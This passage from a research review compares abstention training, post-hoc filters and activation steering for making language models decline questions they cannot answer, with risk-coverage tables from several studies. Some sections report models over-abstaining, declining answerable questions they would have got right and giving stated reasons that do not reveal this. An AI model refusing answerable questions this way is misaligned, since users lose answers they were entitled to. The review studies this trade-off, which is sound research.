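Zhang and colleagues therefore compared methods at matched coverage and worked out where any difference in risk came from. They start with the answers that a model gives before any abstention method is applied. A method can remove a wrong answer from that list by replacing it with a right one or by withholding it. It can also spoil an answer that was right. Hence

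errors left = errors before − (errors corrected − right answers spoiled) − errors withheld.

Dividing by the number of questions answered gives the risk at coverage c:

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. G_ans, which Zhang and colleagues call answering ability, is the net number of corrected answers as a share of the questions answered. G_dis, or distinguishing ability, is the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

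Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions wrong and a method withholds 50 of the 100 answers, so r₀ is 0.6 and c is 0.5. The formula becomes r = 1.2 − G_ans − G_dis. The table uses the averages Zhang and colleagues measured for TruthRL and for semantic entropy, which checks whether ten further samples agree.

| Method | G_ans | G_dis | Errors withheld | Errors left among 50 answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
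| Withholding at random | 0 | 60% | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| Withholding by semantic entropy | 0 | 84.6% | 42.3 | 17.7 | 35% |
| TruthRL | 5.1% | 84.3% | 42.2 | 15.3 | 31% |
| Withholding only errors | 0 | 100% | 50 | 10 | 20% |

TruthRL and semantic entropy withhold almost the same number of wrong answers. TruthRL has lower risk because it also corrects two or three others, which a filter on a fixed model can't do.

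The averages come from nine combinations of model and dataset with different error rates and coverages, so the 31% only illustrates the formula. In one real case, Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions with a risk of 16.2%. Semantic entropy applied to the original model had a risk of 22.1% at the same coverage. The difference of 5.9 points combines a 6.1-point reduction from answering ability and a 0.2-point increase from distinguishing ability.

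A weaker filter, which withholds answers based on the probability of their words, gives a risk of about 38%. Under the formula, 16 points of TruthRL's 22-point lead would then come from better judgement. Someone who compared TruthRL only with this filter could conclude that training had taught the model to recognise its limits unusually well.

One weakness of the split is that G_dis credits a method for abstaining on any question the starting model got wrong, even if the model learned the answer during training and would have answered correctly.

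### Training for accuracy, then selecting

If TruthRL's advantage comes from better answers, a developer could get those answers from ordinary training and use a filter to decide when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues call this recipe TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". It first uses GRPO to train the model with the binary reward and a prompt that doesn't offer "I don't know", then applies selective answering.

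They trained Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, with no web pages. For comparison, they also trained them on the same questions with R-Tuning, with UCPO (the GRPO variant that adjusts the credit for abstaining) and with TruthRL at three abstention rewards. Then they set each filter to give exactly as many answers as the trained model gave. The table shows risk in percent, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

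| Coverage matched to | Average coverage | Risk of that method | Original model + semantic entropy | Original model + probe | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7 | 29.0 | 23.6 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| UCPO | 41.4 | 32.0 | 24.6 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |
| TruthRL, reward +0.5 | 55.4 | 28.1 | 31.4 | 31.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| TruthRL, reward 0 | 55.8 | 26.9 | 31.3 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
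| TruthRL, reward −0.5 | 55.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 25.9 |

On these questions, abstention training with R-Tuning or UCPO led to higher average risk than using the untrained model with a good filter. TruthRL's average risk was about 4 points lower than that of the untrained model with its filters, but accuracy training eliminated that difference. TAPS with the probe, a small classifier run on a model's activations, had an average risk 1.5 points below TruthRL's, 8.1 below R-Tuning's and 9.4 below UCPO's.

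TAPS with the probe had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, but that lead depends on one model, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, by an average of 5 points. On the two non-reasoning models, it won only eight of 18, and TruthRL's mean risk was 0.3 points lower. The evidence supports a clear win for TAPS on the reasoning model and a tie on the other two. Nothing here suggests that TruthRL is better than a good filter at deciding when to abstain. Zhang and colleagues draw a parallel to earlier work on classification, where the gains from learning when to reject an input could come from a stronger classifier.

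Accuracy training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every combination and lowered the filters' risk in 81 of 90 comparisons, but it also made the model's own signs of doubt less clear. On Natural Questions, where Qwen2.5-7B answered 14.7% of the questions at UCPO's coverage, accuracy training raised the risk with semantic entropy from 19.8% to 36.9%. This is probably because training made the samples agree more often, even on wrong answers. Many answers would then tie for the highest confidence, and the researchers broke ties at random. With a new probe fitted to the trained model, the risk instead fell from 28.2% to 23.8%.

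The abstention reward did not reliably control TruthRL's coverage on the other datasets either. Average coverage stayed between 55% and 56% at all three reward levels. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the three versions differed by less than 5 points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the version with the highest abstention reward answered the most questions, 45.5% against 38.2% for the version with the lowest reward. This is consistent with the explanation that GRPO does not preserve the size of the penalty.

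A developer can add a probe to a model already trained with TruthRL, as Zhang and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B. The probe can withhold more answers but can't restore those the model never wrote, so it can only lower coverage. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes beat TAPS at low coverage, but TAPS did better near TruthRL's own coverage. On TriviaQA the two performed almost the same.

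All three models have only 7 or 8 billion weights, and the questions ask for a short fact from memory. Results could differ for long answers, questions with supplied documents, and tasks with many steps. Grading errors matter less. The grading model agreed with human labels on 91% of 300 replies, and 25 of its 27 mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, so the true risks are probably lower than those in the table. Agreement was similar for the original, accuracy-trained and TruthRL models. A more serious limitation is that the probe needs thousands of graded answers from the same dataset as the test.

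### A second comparison, on a larger model

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026), a separate group compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. They trained four variants with reinforcement learning, giving 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, where t is the answering threshold stated in the prompt. For one variant, the reward used t = 0.75 regardless of the threshold in the prompt. For the other approach, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a copy of it as a selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, each marked right or wrong. They used another 500 marked answers to convert the selector's scores into probabilities.

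They trained the variants at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90%, and tested everything at 65% and 85%. The table averages the results of the two tests on 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

| Method | Coverage | Risk | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | 45 | 34 |
| Four reinforcement-learning variants | 27.5–46.3% | 22.1–31.0% | 20–32 | 6–14 |
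| Original model, filtered by P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 16 | 5 |
| Original model, filtered by the selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 26 | 4 |

Three of the four variants answered about as many questions as the selector let through, or fewer, and 22% to 29% of their answers were wrong, against 14.5% for the selector. The fourth answered more questions, and 31% of its answers were wrong. Compared with the original model, the selector left about 30 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 19 fewer right ones.

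The choice of filter made a large difference here too. Even after rescaling with the 500 marked answers, P(True) let through only two of 2,000 answers at the 85% threshold, both right. The selector let through 21% of the 2,000, and 11% of those were wrong, which meets the threshold.

This evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker than it looks in the table. Each variant trained on 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector, and results varied so much between random seeds that the researchers couldn't rank the four variants. They also marked answers by exact match with a list of accepted wordings. In a sample of 150 replies, a human reviewer accepted 40 that the matching had counted as wrong. Training on such marks penalizes some correct answers, as TruthRL's rule-based checker probably did.

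### Filters on unfamiliar questions

Terven and colleagues also tested everything on 500 questions from Natural Questions without refitting. The selector answered 9.5% of them and got 43% of those wrong, at thresholds meant to keep errors to at most 35% and 15%. It would have scored higher by answering nothing. The reinforcement-learning variants did worse, getting 48.5% to 58.5% of their answers wrong. The selector still ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.79, but its probabilities no longer matched how often the model was right, so the thresholds let too many errors through.

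Rodriguez and Rohrbach measure the loss in answered questions another way in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their main measure is the largest share of questions a model can answer with at most 5% of its answers wrong. They trained models on maths problems and tested them on maths, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Coverage at 5% risk, maths | Coverage at 5% risk, other subjects |
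|---|---|---|
| Accuracy training plus a separate classifier | 33.6% | 1.5% |
| RLCR (stated confidence, Brier-style reward) | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| CARE (their method) | 42.4% | 15.9% |

The classifier worked well on the subject it was trained on and was almost useless on others. RLCR's low figures mean that its error rate usually exceeded 5% even among its most confident answers.

RLCR pushes the stated confidence in each answer towards 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that this leaves too little distinction among the confident answers. CARE instead pools answers to many questions, sorts them by confidence and finds the lowest cutoff at which the answers above it stay within a given error rate. It rewards right answers for lying above the cutoff and wrong answers for lying below it, with larger rewards for greater distances. With the cutoff at 0.5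 and a squared distance, a right answer at 0.7 gets a reward of 0.04 and a right answer at 0.3 gets −0.04. Training repeats this for several error rates. It also rewards varied confidence values, because models tend to fall back on round numbers such as 0.8 and 0.9.

After training on HotpotQA's questions instead, CARE answered 23.6% of unfamiliar questions at 5% risk (one error in 20 answers), and RLCR answered 12.3%. These figures are upper limits for a deployer, because Rodriguez and Rohrbach picked the best cutoff using the test answers. Even with that advantage, both methods left more than three-quarters of unfamiliar questions unanswered.

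The success of TAPS with a probe therefore applies to developers who can collect marked answers to the kind of question their users ask. Abstention training carries over to new datasets to some extent. TruthRL trained only on CRAG, and it lowered Llama's risk on Natural Questions from 53% to 41% and on HotpotQA from 61% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their probes across datasets. Terven and colleagues tested both approaches on a new dataset, and neither was good enough to use.

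### Which right answers disappear

Risk and coverage don't show which questions a model should have answered. To find them, Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions each penalty-trained model declined in at least half of 16 attempts and checked how the model trained without a penalty did on them. Multiplying the percentages it got wrong and right by the number of declined questions gives the numbers of errors avoided and right answers given up.

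| Questions | Penalty λ | Questions declined | Errors avoided | Right answers given up | Errors, out of declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2,538 problems) | 1 | 154 | about 100 | about 52 | 65% |
| | 2 | 200 | about 115 | about 83 | 58% |
| | 5 | 321 | about 143 | about 176 | 45% |
| | 10 | 878 | about 216 | about 660 | 25% |
| MedMCQA (4,183 questions) | 1 | 2,020 | about 1,260 | about 760 | 62% |
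| | 2 | 3,448 | about 1,940 | about 1,500 | 56% |
| | 5 | 3,958 | about 2,070 | about 1,880 | 52% |

The no-penalty model gets 11.4% of MATH problems wrong, so a model that declined problems at random would avoid an error about once in every nine abstentions. At λ = 1, about two in three of the trained model's abstentions avoided an error. At λ = 10, the model gave up about three right answers for every error it avoided. That exchange is worthwhile under a penalty of 10, because answering the 878 problems it declined would lose an average of 1.7 points each.

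On the medical questions, much less of the improvement comes from choosing well which questions to decline. The no-penalty model gets half of them wrong, so about half of random abstentions would avoid an error, compared with 62% of the λ = 1 model's abstentions. The λ = 1 model declined nearly half of the questions. Errors seem harder to predict on questions that depend on memorized facts than on maths problems, at least for this model of 1.7 billion weights, though the maths model is larger, which may explain some of the difference.

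Even when abstaining raises a model's average score, the model can decline questions that it should answer. At λ = 10, a model should answer only if its chance of being correct is at least 91%. Mohamadi and colleagues list two logic puzzles that the no-penalty model solved in every attempt but the λ = 10 model mistakenly declined about 70% of the time. The λ = 10 model also declined two other puzzles every time, and was right to, because the no-penalty model solved them 86% and 88% of the time, just below the threshold.

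In one of the puzzles it should have answered, the λ = 10 model followed the same reasoning as the no-penalty model, ruled out the same assumption and stopped just before the solution. Its stated reasons were the time spent and the complexity. The stated reasons were of this kind, such as "This is taking too long", in 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read. In another 23% the reason was that the problem was too hard, and in 14% it was a contradiction the model had reached. The wording was similar whether the abstention avoided an error or lost a right answer, so a user can't tell from the stated reason which has happened.

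## Whether training achieves what steering attempts

No published experiment appears to have given the same questions to a steered model and to a copy trained by reinforcement learning to abstain. Lavi and colleagues compared their direction with prompts and a classifier. Hasanov and colleagues compared theirs with prompts, confidence thresholds and a bonus for the "Unanswerable" option. Zhang and colleagues tested R-Tuning, UCPO and TruthRL against confidence thresholds but not against steering. Any comparison of abstention training with activation steering therefore has to draw on separate studies, which used different models and questions.

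*Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) describes a method that trains steering into a model's weights. The method sets two target activations for one chosen layer, one for questions the model can answer and one for questions it can't. It trains a copy of that layer until its output is close to the right target, then puts the trained weights back into the model. Training involves only that layer, so it takes much less computation than ordinary fine-tuning, and the finished model needs no steering vector at run time. CASAL doesn't use a reward, though, so we can't infer from it what reinforcement learning would do.

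In principle, training can do whatever uniform steering does, because adding the same vector for every question is equivalent to changing a constant in the layer's output. A trained layer can also shift its output by different amounts for known and unknown questions, as CASAL's does. It is still unclear whether training finds a better rule in practice.

### Which questions each method declines

At its strongest setting, Lavi and colleagues' steering produced abstentions barely better targeted than random ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) provides comparable figures for trained models. It tests three models fine-tuned to abstain, and the models they were fine-tuned from, on 1,000 questions with retrieved documents. The table compares two of the fine-tuned models with Lavi and colleagues' steering. The last column, calculated from the other two, assumes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable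 questions.

| Model | Answerable questions attempted | Unanswerable questions declined | Abstentions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, not fine-tuned, with a fine-tuned model's prompt template | 75.9% | 75.7% | 76% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 43.6% | 89.3% | 61% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 42.7% | 89.7% | 61% |
| Steering, α = 2 (Lavi and colleagues) | 4.8% | 96.8% | 50% |
| Steering, α = −2 (Lavi and colleagues) | 98.0% | 19.4% | 91% |

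A model that rarely abstains can score well in the last column while answering most of the questions it should decline, so that column can't be used to rank the methods. The first two rows are easier to compare, since both models were given the same questions. Trust-Align 3B declined 13.6 percentage points more of the unanswerable questions than the 3B model with only a new template, but attempted 32.3 points fewer of the answerable ones.

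Trust-Align 3B was also poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. The other models in the study correctly answered an average of 65.7% of the 395 it declined, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions, so the declined questions were only slightly harder than average. The model it was trained from answered 43.2% of them correctly. Abstain-R1 3B, the only one of the three described as trained with reinforcement learning, scored 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the model it started from. *DeclineCraft* concludes that fine-tuning moves models along the trade-off between answering and abstaining but doesn't improve the trade-off itself. TruthRL did better than that on factual questions, so the conclusion may not hold for every kind of training.

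*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested steering on 4,000 birthday-type questions from PopQA, with three models that were allowed to reply "I don't know". For each question, the researchers collected the model's most likely answer and five random samples. When all six answers were wrong, they called the error uncertain if the most likely answer appeared in at most two of the samples, and confident if it appeared in at least four.

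They built a steering direction from the difference between questions with no right answer among the six and questions with at least one. For a fair comparison with a random vector, they set the strengths so that both vectors changed the model's next-word predictions on ordinary Wikipedia sentences equally. The table shows how many percentage points abstention rose on each kind of question. In the gated version, they steered the model only on questions that a probe had flagged as probably beyond its knowledge.

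| Questions | Steering | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | Uniform | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors | Random vector | +7 | +9 | +1 |
| Uncertain errors | Gated | +29 | +25 | +17 |
| Confident errors | Uniform | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Right answers | Uniform | +7 | +3 | +0.8 |
| Right answers | Gated | +2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

This is much more selective than the 50.4% at Lavi and colleagues' strongest setting, but the effect is small. In Gemma, uniform steering withheld only about 70 of the 904 uncertain and confident errors and lost 5 of 644 right answers, so more than 90% of the extra abstentions fell on errors. Gemma is the most favorable case, since Llama lost a much larger share of its right answers.

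These results also give more direct evidence for gating than Hasanov and colleagues had. When Sadeghi and Becker weakened the uniform steering until it lost as many right answers as the gated version, it raised abstention on uncertain errors by 25 points in Llama, 12 in Qwen and 15 in Gemma, compared with 29, 25 and 17 for the gated version. The gate can also be based on how spread out the model's probabilities are for the first word of its answer, which worked better than the probe in Llama but not in Qwen or Gemma.

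Steering hardly affected confident errors, which outnumbered uncertain ones in Llama and Gemma. Reinforcement learning may have a similar weakness, because GRPO can't reinforce abstention on a question where the model always gives the same wrong answer. None of these studies sorts a trained model's remaining errors into uncertain and confident ones, so this possibility is untested.

The direction may also have strengthened the models' existing tendency to abstain. Without steering, they abstained on 57% to 78% of the questions, and for most of the questions that Sadeghi and Becker labeled as having no right answer, the model's most likely reply was already an abstention. The direction therefore mainly separated questions the models would decline anyway from ones they would get right. A model that rarely abstains without steering might respond differently.

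### Changing the level of caution after release

A deployer can change a steering strength at any time, but the number has no fixed meaning. Sadeghi and Becker had to use strengths ten times smaller for Gemma than for Llama and Qwen, though they had already scaled each vector to the length of the model's activations. To keep errors below one answer in four, a deployer would have to try several strengths on questions with known answers and measure the error rate at each. A probe's cutoff needs the same kind of tuning.

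Most abstention-trained models have no such control. When He et al. stated different accuracy targets in the prompt, TruthRL's abstention rate barely changed. The main exception is their own method, RLEC, whose abstention rate rises with the stated target.

RLEC also gives fine-grained control. He and colleagues tested it on problems from two years of the AIME competition, raising the target in steps of 0.01 up to 0.95. Abstention kept rising smoothly above 0.90, the highest target used in training. As the target rose through its lower range, wrong answers fell while right answers stayed nearly constant, so the model was first giving up answers that were likely to be wrong. The share of its answers that were right generally met the target on these problems but fell far short on obscure facts.

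With RLEC, the user sets a target accuracy for the answers, which is easier to interpret than a steering strength. This control depends on details of the training. The model hardly learned to distinguish targets when He and colleagues scaled down the rewards for high targets from the start, and its abstention rate fluctuated sharply when they never scaled them down.

### The answers that are still given

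Training changes both when a model abstains and how well it answers. Zhang and colleagues traced TruthRL's advantage over a good filter to a net gain in corrected answers.

Steering towards "unknown" doesn't seem to do this. Sadeghi and Becker also looked at errors on questions the model could sometimes answer, where at least one of its five samples had been right. Steering corrected 11% of these errors in Llama and 3% in both Qwen and Gemma. A random vector did about as well, correcting 6% in Llama and Qwen and 9% in Gemma. There were only 33 to 71 such questions per model, so the differences mean little. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that the vector only changed the model's choice between nearly tied answers and didn't help it recall the fact.

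A direction for truthfulness may help more, but *HACK* (2025) finds that steering reduces hallucinations only when the model has the relevant knowledge. The benefit also depended on where the vector was added. Adding it to the residual stream, the running total that each layer updates and passes on, lowered factual accuracy enough to cancel the benefit. The abstention studies usually add their vectors there too.

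How much damage steering does is often unknown. Itai and colleagues used a judge that recorded only whether the model abstained, so their figures don't show whether its remaining answers were right or even fluent. Lavi and colleagues also measured abstention under steering but not the accuracy of the remaining answers.

Training can also make correct answers wrong, and net accuracy doesn't show how often this happens. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) compares ReFrain, which adds abstention to a frozen model that answers questions about images, with EmbLoRA, which trains a small addition to the model. On new images, EmbLoRA had higher net accuracy on answerable questions because it corrected more wrong answers. ReFrain made more correct abstentions and kept every answer that had been correct. A hospital that has already checked a model's answers might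 prefer ReFrain despite its lower net accuracy.

### Data, computing and access

Steering takes much less computing than reinforcement learning, but it still needs labeled questions. Lavi and colleagues used 1,200 questions per dataset to compute the averages and 800 to choose among the candidate directions. A model with 32 layers and, say, five token positions has 160 candidates. Testing them all on 800 questions takes 128,000 runs of the model, but each run only has to produce the first word of the reply, and no weights change. Itai and colleagues used only 64 pairs of questions for each direction. Sadeghi and Becker needed six answers to each of 4,000 questions to find out which ones the models could answer.

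He and colleagues trained RLEC on 30,000 questions for five passes, generating a group of responses to each question in every pass. Reinforcement learning also needs a right answer for each question, whereas finding a steering direction for flawed questions requires examples already labeled as flawed.

The difference in cost matters less to a company that already trains its models with reinforcement learning, because it could add a penalty for errors to a run it had planned. Someone who downloads an open model would find it far easier to make a direction or a probe than to retrain the model. A customer who can use a model only through a company's servers usually can't read or change its activations and has to rely on the company's training.

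A deployer who switches to a different model has to repeat some of this work. Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions from one model to another using a linear map fitted on ordinary text. The transferred steering direction had only 30% to 79% of the effect on uncertain errors that the second model's own direction had. A transferred probe achieved 89% to 96% of the above-chance detection performance of the second model's own probe.

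### Whether training changes the internal signal

Steering relies on a signal the model already has about what it knows. If abstention training only changes how the model acts on this signal, steering the original model could in principle lead to the same decisions about when to answer. If training produces a better signal, steering the original model can't match the trained model.

The behavioral evidence, which doesn't involve looking inside the models, favors the first possibility. The starting model had a similar error rate on the questions where TruthRL abstained and on those chosen by semantic entropy, which measures only that model's own uncertainty. Che and colleagues' models, trained until they refused every question, still gave right answers when forced to reply.

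Zhang and colleagues measured how well four confidence estimators ranked right answers above wrong ones before and after training for accuracy alone. Most changes were modest in the two Qwen models. In Llama, the three estimators that use the model's own probabilities or answers often became much worse, especially on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while the fourth, a probe on the model's activations, stayed comparatively stable. The activations therefore still distinguished right answers from wrong ones after training. But the researchers refitted the probe on the trained model's activations, so this doesn't show that the signal stayed in the same direction.

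Other kinds of training can weaken the signal. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* reports that the same probe procedure made fewer correct abstentions after post-training. The rate fell from 67.85% to 61.94% when the procedure could lose no right answers, and from 80.56% to 74.05% when it could lose 0.5% of them.

*SEAT* (2025) describes a more serious loss after fine-tuning a model on facts about invented subjects. Beforehand, the model's activations clearly separated familiar facts from invented ones. Afterwards, they no longer separated either familiar or newly learned facts from a second set of invented facts that the model had never seen, and the model confidently answered questions it would previously have declined. *SEAT* suggests that ordinary fine-tuning shifts the activations too far from where earlier training had left them, so its method updates only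 a small part of the weights.

A model's refusal direction may be easier to change than its truthfulness direction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions and finds similar truthfulness directions but different refusal directions. A refusal direction from the post-trained model worked in the base model, but not vice versa.

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares the word predictions at each layer of Olmo-3-7B with and without "Unknown" among the answer options. Adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" mainly in the later layers, and the rise came mostly from training the model to imitate example replies, not from reinforcement learning. The probability of "Unknown" was almost the same on questions the model got right without the option but answered "Unknown" with it,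 and on questions it got wrong even without the option. Raising that probability for every question would therefore tend to increase abstention on both.

These studies suggest that a signal of knowledge usually survives training that leaves most of the model intact, and that post-training changes how the model turns that signal into a reply. None of them compared a model before and after training with a ternary reward, so this is an inference from other kinds of training. Researchers have also begun to combine internal signals with training. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) uses the model's internal beliefs to build fine-tuning data for abstention, with the aim of avoiding both excessive refusal and excessive hallucination.

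### A fair test

A fair test would start every method from the same model, one that both research groups have studied, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and use the same questions and grader. Some questions would ask about facts the model may not know, and others would have a flaw, such as a missing detail or an invented name. Researchers would report results for the two kinds separately, because a steering direction built for one can work poorly on the other.

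They would then vary the steering strength and record coverage and risk at each setting. Suppose, on 100 questions, one strength gives 80 answers, 32 of them wrong, and the next gives 60 answers, 21 of them wrong. Suppose also that a model trained to abstain gives 70 answers, 21 of them wrong, for a risk of 30%. Using each strength on a random half of the questions would also give 70 answers on average, with 26.5 wrong, for a risk of 38%. The trained model's risk is therefore 8 percentage points lower at the same coverage.

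Part of that lead may come from better answers rather than better selection of which questions to decline. To separate the two effects, researchers would also train a copy for accuracy alone and steer it. If the steered copy gives 70 answers with 22 wrong, nearly all of the trained model's lead came from better answers, and steering was almost as good as training at selecting which questions to decline. The comparison should also include gated steering and a probe with a threshold, each applied to both the original model and the accuracy-trained copy.

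Each method should have the same number of labeled questions for tuning, with separate questions for the final test. Training would need several runs with different random seeds, because Terven and colleagues found that results varied too much between seeds to rank their variants. The steering direction should be chosen by how well it steers, because in Sadeghi and Becker's tests on truthfulness, the direction that best detected true answers moved the model's preference for them only 21% to 64% as much as the direction given by the plain difference in averages.

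The grading method can also change the result. Che and Li repeated the published steering of Gemma 2 on 400 questions about unknown entities. A grader that judged each reply by its meaning counted 132 abstentions without steering and 316 (79%) with it. A rule that searched for set phrases found 130 and 369 (92%) in the same replies.

To find out what abstention training does to the signal, researchers would extract a direction from the model before training and another afterwards, then test each direction in both versions of the model. If the old direction still separates known from unknown questions in the trained model, training has mostly changed how the model acts on the signal. If only the new direction works, the signal has moved. If neither works, training has probably weakened it. Subtracting the new direction from a model that abstains too often would also show whether a deployer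 can recover answers that training suppressed, which a filter can't recover.
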